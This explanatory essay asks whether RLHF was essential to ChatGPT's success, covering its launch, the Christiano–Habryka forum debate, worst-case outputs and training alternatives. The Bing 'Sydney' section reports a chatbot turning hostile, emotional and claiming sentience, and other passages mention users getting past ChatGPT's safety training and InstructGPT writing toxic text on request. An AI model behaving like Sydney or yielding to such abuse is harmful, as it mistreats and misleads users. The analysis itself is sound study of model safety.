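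Character.AI's popularity suggests that a chatbot didn't have to be a good assistant to attract a large audience, and that Google might have found an audience for LaMDA if it had let people talk to the model freely. Character.AI warned users that everything its characters said was made up, so hallucination hurt it less than it hurt Galactica.

Character.AI's success has two weaknesses as a test of whether a chatbot could become popular without RLHF. The company hadn't published its training method, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it used preference training. And much of its growth came after ChatGPT had made millions of people curious about chatbots, so we can't tell how many people would have used Character.AI if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

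### A launch that OpenAI expected to be small

OpenAI also nearly shelved ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that beta testers were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the right data to train them. It went back to the general chatbot, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that he hadn't known whether it would work.

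OpenAI called ChatGPT's release a "research preview" and let people use the chatbot for free. Willison (2025) recalls that Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it as an early demo with many limitations, and repeats Brockman's remark to Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" with it. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI told staff not to describe the release as a product launch, and that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market.

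Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account that Willison quotes. More than a million people used it in the first five days. Altman told an audience in January that he would have expected about a tenth of the attention.

These low forecasts are weaker evidence about ChatGPT's quality than they seem. Schulman told Kara Manke, in an interview for UC Berkeley, that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 and that the staff weren't excited about a chatbot built on a weaker model. Someone who had only used customer-service bots would have judged ChatGPT very differently.

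Estimates of how many people used ChatGPT by January 2023 vary. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly active users, using web traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gave the bank's figure as 123 million and described it both as active users and as unique visitors. These measures can differ because a person who visits from a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors, and someone the busy site turned away may count as one.

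Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) estimated just over 5 million users around the same time. The two estimates may cover different weeks, but that probably doesn't explain a roughly twentyfold gap. The UBS estimate is therefore better evidence of enormous public interest than of how many people found ChatGPT useful. Even the Forbes figure is 50 times the highest guess in the staff's bet, which covered only the first week.

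### How the builders explained it

Schulman told Manke he thought ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and that it may have hallucinated just little enough for people to tolerate it. He also thought people learned what to do with it by watching one another. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested the chatbot on 30 or 40 friends and family members, who liked it but didn't rave about it.

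The last detail supports his point about people learning from one another. A tester who can't think of anything to ask will find little use for even an excellent assistant. The model was much the same after the launch, but users had thousands of suggestions from screenshots like the ones that filled Schulman's Twitter feed.

Heaven (2023) interviewed Schulman and three colleagues for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Schulman said that ChatGPT didn't differ much from earlier models on standard benchmarks, but was more accessible and better at inferring what users wanted. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said that adding conversational data had a big positive effect. Jan Leike said that similar models had been on the API for months, and credited both the dialogue format and training that brought the model closer to what people wanted. But he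 also said that he and his colleagues didn't understand the chatbot's viral spread.

Heaven called RLHF ChatGPT's "secret sauce." The people who built ChatGPT were less definite, although Schulman and Leike had both worked on RLHF and had reason to be proud of it. The team's impressions are valuable because they had used versions of the model that outsiders never saw. However, they were explaining a success after the fact, and none of them gave measurements that separated the effect of RLHF from that of other factors. Their memories also differ. Fedus recalled that the private beta had given the team confidence, while Schulman and Brockman described a lukewarm response.

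Schulman told Patel that the dialogue format also made the model easier to train. Contractors working on the earlier instruction-following models had to decide how to complete a text helpfully, which he considered confusing. For a chat model, they already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. If he is right, the format improved both the demonstrations and the rankings. Fedus's "big positive impact" would then include gains in both SFT and RLHF, but the interviews don't show how much belongs to each.

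Patel asked whether an outsider could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close," though not with a single round of training on answers written by people. Without reinforcement learning, he thought, they would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers. He also thought that putting a chat interface on the RLHF model OpenAI had released just before ChatGPT would have come fairly close, but that this model, which lacked the conversational training, was less factually accurate and worse at knowing its limits.

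### Interface, price, timing and word of mouth

The chat window alone can't explain ChatGPT's success. BlenderBot 3's website had one too, along with web search, long-term memory and a way to see how the chatbot had arrived at each reply. *Inside OpenAI* (Gergely, 2023) lists conversation history as an addition to ChatGPT in December 2022, so at launch people couldn't return to an old conversation. The window probably helped because the model could handle follow-up questions.

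Price is a better explanation for why the Playground had a small audience. Customers who pay for every attempt have less reason to ask for silly poems, which made good screenshots. Giving ChatGPT away was expensive for OpenAI. Kahn reports that the company expected less than $30 million in revenue in 2022, and that Altman put the computing cost at a few cents per chat. At 5 cents each, ten chats for each of the first million users would have cost $500,000. But BlenderBot 3 and Galactica were also free, so price can't explain why ChatGPT did better than they did.

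Timing seems to have influenced OpenAI's decision to bring back the chatbot more than it influenced the public's response. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made AI fashionable in 2022, and Forbes gave this excitement as one reason for the decision. Meta's Galactica came out two weeks earlier, amid the same excitement and from a far better-known company, but it did not catch on.

Word of mouth can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in popularity. Suppose two chatbots each start with 1,000 users, and each new user of the weaker one persuades an average of 0.9 other people to try it. The first 1,000 users bring in 900 more, who bring in another 810, and the total never exceeds 10,000. If each new user of the better chatbot persuades an average of 1.1 people, the total reaches about 1.3 million after 50 rounds and is still growing. These numbers are invented,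 and real growth slows as a product runs out of new people to reach. But they show how ChatGPT could have many times more users than BlenderBot 3 without being many times more useful.

For the same reason, RLHF's share of the credit can't be calculated from the number of users. If ChatGPT was only just good enough to spread, as Schulman's remark about a threshold suggests, a modest improvement from any one of RLHF, the conversational data or the newer base model could have turned it from a curiosity into a mass product.

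## Would ChatGPT have been a viable product without RLHF?

OpenAI could probably have made ChatGPT a success without RLHF, but only by putting similar effort into a substitute, such as several rounds of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on corrected answers. A model trained only to imitate one batch of human-written conversations would have been riskier, because it would probably have behaved worse when users provoked it. In early 2023, two well-informed people argued about this on an internet forum, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then seemed to be a test case.

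### Christiano and Habryka

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a forum post of 25 January 2023, defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Critics who shared his worry that advanced AI might be dangerous said that RLHF had made AI more useful and profitable, and so had hastened the danger it was meant to reduce. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would have adopted it by then anyway.

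Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could write this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. This was wrong because OpenAI had also changed the base model. Christiano pointed to significant capability gains between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Habryka had a better argument that doesn't depend on the premise. He thought good training data for SFT would have been much harder to produce, and that SFT would have given OpenAI less control over details such as keeping the chatbot from saying controversial things. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and thought RLHF had removed this barrier to commercial use. Christiano agreed that SFT was worse, but thought the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. BlenderBot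 3 fits both accounts, because Meta built it on a weak base model and didn't use RLHF.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano listed three things he thought mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, it had made the chatbot easy to try, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF, and cited the modest difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as evidence.

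Christiano's claim that training on good dialogues would have worked "nearly as well" as RLHF is hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT experiment, in which contractors preferred the RLHF model to its SFT baseline almost three-quarters of the time. But that baseline was trained on short, mostly single-turn demonstrations rather than good dialogues, and nobody outside OpenAI could test how GPT-3.5 would perform after training on those.

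### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of research investment would have, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

Christiano objected that many other things had also influenced investment, including Google's decisions, the original GPT-3 and the existence of OpenAI. If each deserved credit on that scale, their effects would add up to far more than the variation they were supposed to explain. He also thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He therefore thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

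Habryka assumed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that about half of that could vary from year to year. He assumed that about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, would depend on how well new products did. His $10 billion figure was 8% to 20% of that amount.

Christiano had not realized that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. He said he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%, and he partly withdrew his objection about adding up. The effects of independent causes combine as squares, so a hundred causes that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical variation of

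√(100 × 10²) = 100,

or $100 billion, not $1,000 billion.

They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building such systems. Both said they were very uncertain. Their estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so RLHF's share would be smaller, especially if another method could have replaced it.

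Christiano argued that speeding up progress this way also had a benefit, because holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change when they found out what it could do.

### Why the worst answers matter

Whether a company releases a chatbot may depend much less on the chatbot's typical answers than on its worst ones. One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that RLHF was only modestly better than SFT at producing good responses but had a bigger advantage at avoiding bad ones. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, added that average scores on tame test questions are a poor guide to what will happen when people try to abuse a company's product.

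Preference tests can miss this. Suppose a million people each have ten conversations with a new chatbot, and one conversation in 1,000 produces something that would embarrass the company. That makes 10,000 embarrassing conversations, any of which could end up in a newspaper. If better training reduces the rate to one in 100,000, the number falls to 100. Yet a test on 1,000 ordinary prompts would include about one bad answer before the improvement and probably none after it, so the win rate would hardly change.

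Another commenter replied that it depends on the use. He generated five answers and picked the best, so he didn't care about the worst. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being bad, a skilled user choosing among five drafts will find them all bad only once in 100,000 tries. But at least one of the five will be bad 41% of the time, which matters to a company that is responsible for everything its chatbot writes.

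There is less evidence about bad answers than about average ones. In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI reported two relevant measures for GPT-3 and its fine-tuned versions, combining results across model sizes.

| Measure (lower is better) | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers unsuitable for a customer assistant | 18.9% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Toxicity score on a standard set of prompts | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

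SFT accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in suitability and nearly all of the improvement in toxicity. RLHF then removed about 18% of the remaining unsuitable answers, a useful gain but seemingly too small to decide whether the product was viable. However, most of the prompts behind these figures came from people who weren't attacking the model.

RLHF protects against abuse only if the raters reward resistance to it. Ouyang and colleagues found that when a prompt told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size. InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions, and OpenAI's contractors had put helpfulness first when ranking its training data.

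*Llama 2* has better evidence about the worst answers. Meta trained two versions of its chat model with RLHF, but used adversarial prompts in that stage for only one of them. That version gave fewer answers that Meta's safety reward model scored very low, and it was no less helpful. So RLHF can improve a model's worst answers if the training includes adversarial prompts. The experiment doesn't show that SFT on the same prompts would have failed, and Meta's model had already learned quickly from a few thousand safe demonstrations.

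LIMA, which was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, often complied with malicious requests, but hardly any of its training examples covered them. A good prompt alone made the largest Llama 2 base model almost as safe as Meta's RLHF version. These tests used fixed lists of requests, whereas real abusers keep trying until something works. Abusers also got past ChatGPT's training soon after its launch, so a chatbot evidently didn't have to be secure to be viable.

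### Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Some users reported that it became emotional or openly hostile, according to gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it integrated OpenAI's GPT model into Bing*. It also claimed to be sentient, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4 Powered Bing Chat Still Crazy?* In many of these conversations it called itself Sydney, its codename at Microsoft.

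Branwen soon proposed an explanation, which Willison summarized in his blog post *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*. Branwen suspected that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without the RLHF used in ChatGPT, and had rushed it out to beat Google. Habryka took this as new evidence for his side because, if Branwen was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best method after RLHF and the result was "economically unviable".

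Branwen's evidence was circumstantial. Sydney repeated itself and drifted further from normal behavior as a conversation went on, as he would expect of a model that had learned only by imitation. Microsoft had also had little time since ChatGPT's launch to build its own RLHF system, whereas fine-tuning on sample dialogues is quick and simple. Finally, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering for such models, described at length how the company had made Bing safe, and she mentioned fine-tuning, testing and filters but not reinforcement learning.

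Some of this guesswork was correct. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on a version of it "customized for search", Peters reported in *The Bing AI bot has been secretly running GPT-4*. OpenAI had shown Microsoft the model in the summer of 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

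Branwen then added a note to his comment saying that Sydney's lack of RLHF "has now been confirmed". But Microsoft had confirmed only which base model it used, not how it had trained it, and "more training" could mean more RLHF as easily as a first round of it. Bird's omission is also weak evidence because, as one commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* pointed out, many people in the field use "fine-tuning" for reinforcement learning too. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, wrote that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So Microsoft was using RLHF by then, but he didn't say when it had started. Sydney plausibly had little or no RLHF, but these statements don't establish it.

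Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it would be a poor natural experiment, because it differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. Its base model was newer and more capable. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the post that started the discussion, suggested that failures like Sydney's might be harder to remove from larger models. Bing could also search the web, so asking it about Sydney could fill its prompt with news stories about Sydney's strange behavior.

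Parakhin blamed part of the problem on a fault in how the software labeled messages. In long conversations the model lost track of who had written what, and if the user had been arguing, it continued the argument. gHacks reported that Microsoft released a new tagging system to fix this. RLHF might have made the model less likely to argue back, but the fault had nothing to do with the choice between SFT and RLHF.

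A commenter on Christiano's post agreed with Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, and thought SFT on highly rated answers could do much better. Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, although neither of those had RLHF. If the commenter is right, Sydney's failures don't show how well good SFT would work, which was the point in dispute. Habryka was skeptical and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would remain substantially more catastrophic than ChatGPT's. Parakhin's remark about RLHF models suggests that Microsoft never ran that test.

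John Schulman's later account of GPT-4 also weakens the case. He told Patel that OpenAI's first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used everything it had developed for its instruction-following models, which were its main reinforcement learning project at the time. Those versions were sometimes amazing, but they hallucinated a lot and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". The models trained for chat behaved more sensibly. So RLHF wasn't enough to prevent Sydney's kind of behavior in an early GPT-4, and the conversational data may have done as much as RLHF to prevent it in ChatGPT.

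"Economically unviable" was also too strong. Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running, limited messages per conversation and per day, and soon began to relax the limits. Cutting conversations short made the product less useful, but it helped Microsoft avoid the worst answers without retraining the model. A smaller company might have found the bad publicity harder to survive.

### Contributing and being necessary

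A commenter on Christiano's post defended Habryka's way of counting with the example of two people who found a company that neither could have started alone. If we credit each founder with what would not have happened without them, each gets credit for the whole company, and the total is twice the company's value.

If OpenAI needed both GPT-3.5 and RLHF to make a chatbot good enough to spread, then ChatGPT would not have succeeded without either one. Habryka could then be right that most of ChatGPT's impact depended on RLHF, and someone else could also be right that most of it depended on the base model.

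Without RLHF, OpenAI would have used something else in its place. Schulman thought that repeated supervised fine-tuning, with people editing the model's own answers, could have come close to ChatGPT. He told Patel that one round of human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, however good they were, because a person may write an answer that is beyond the model's abilities and that it can't learn to match. The model is more likely to be capable of producing an edited version of its own answer.

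Schulman said this substitute would look "a bit more like RL", because people would keep responding to what the current model wrote. It would have required more human effort per example, since editing an answer usually takes longer than ranking it. OpenAI also had FeedME, which it had already used in commercial models. PPO was therefore probably replaceable. Doing without any human judgment of the model's own answers seems much harder, especially for abuse that nobody had thought of when writing the demonstrations.

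### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano was confident that someone would have used RLHF on chatbots sooner or later. In ChatGPT's case, he thought Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have done "this or something else equally good". Schulman's account supports much of this. He told Patel that GPT-3 had led him to change what he and his team worked on, and Manke describes the team Schulman led to develop ChatGPT as OpenAI's reinforcement learning team.

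Before ChatGPT, Schulman had worked on WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser. OpenAI's best version learned from demonstrations, wrote many answers to each question and used a reward model trained on human preferences to choose one. His colleagues therefore already knew how to use human preferences without reinforcement learning, though this method took a lot of compute.

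Habryka wasn't persuaded. He argued that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations without ties to Christiano and his colleagues. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

DeepMind published Sparrow, its own chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT, but the work was not independent of OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who helped lead it, had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models before moving to DeepMind. The early spread of RLHF depended on a small group of people who knew one another. That makes it more plausible that RLHF would have arrived later without them, which is a much weaker claim than that it would never have arrived. Once ChatGPT or something like it had shown how many people wanted a chatbot, every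 large AI company would have had a strong reason to look for better training methods.

According to Habryka, who said he might be misremembering, Christiano once argued that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial use, more companies would already have been working on it. The argument looks weak after ChatGPT, because even OpenAI's staff had greatly underestimated the demand for their own product.

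### What companies did afterwards

In October 2023, *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reported that many open-source models were based on supervised fine-tuning, while developers of the leading models used RLHF. The same month, Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023) reported that RLHF was becoming more central across the industry, and that formerly skeptical companies such as Cohere were trying hard to hire engineers to build it.

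Products without RLHF succeeded in narrower roles. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had paying customers before ChatGPT existed, and it needed little more than a model that was good at continuing text. Businesses also built writing tools on the models OpenAI had trained with FeedME. But a general assistant has to deal with whatever strangers type. Vicuna, an open model trained with SFT, became popular, but it was trained on ChatGPT's answers and never had an audience comparable to ChatGPT's. Among widely used general assistants, Bing is the most likely to have launched with SFT alone, if Branwen was right about it.

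That record favors Habryka, but less than it seems to, because companies adopt methods that improve their products even when they could do without them. If users can easily switch to a competitor's chatbot, even a small advantage is worth paying for. Schulman agreed with Patel that GPT-4 had gained about 100 Elo points since its release, and said that most of this came from post-training, including better data and more rounds of collecting it. That gain corresponds to a 64% win rate over the original GPT-4, which was already a viable product.

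Companies also had a safety reason to fine-tune their models. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes harmful and unreliable outputs as significant obstacles to deployment that led developers to invest in fine-tuning. Raters comparing answers can penalize new kinds of bad answers as they appear. Christiano also considered RLHF cleaner and more flexible than the alternatives, since developers can change what they reward.

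The use of preferences has lasted better than the algorithm OpenAI used in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists both InstructGPT and Tülu 3 among its standard training recipes, although Tülu 3 used DPO instead of PPO to learn from comparisons.
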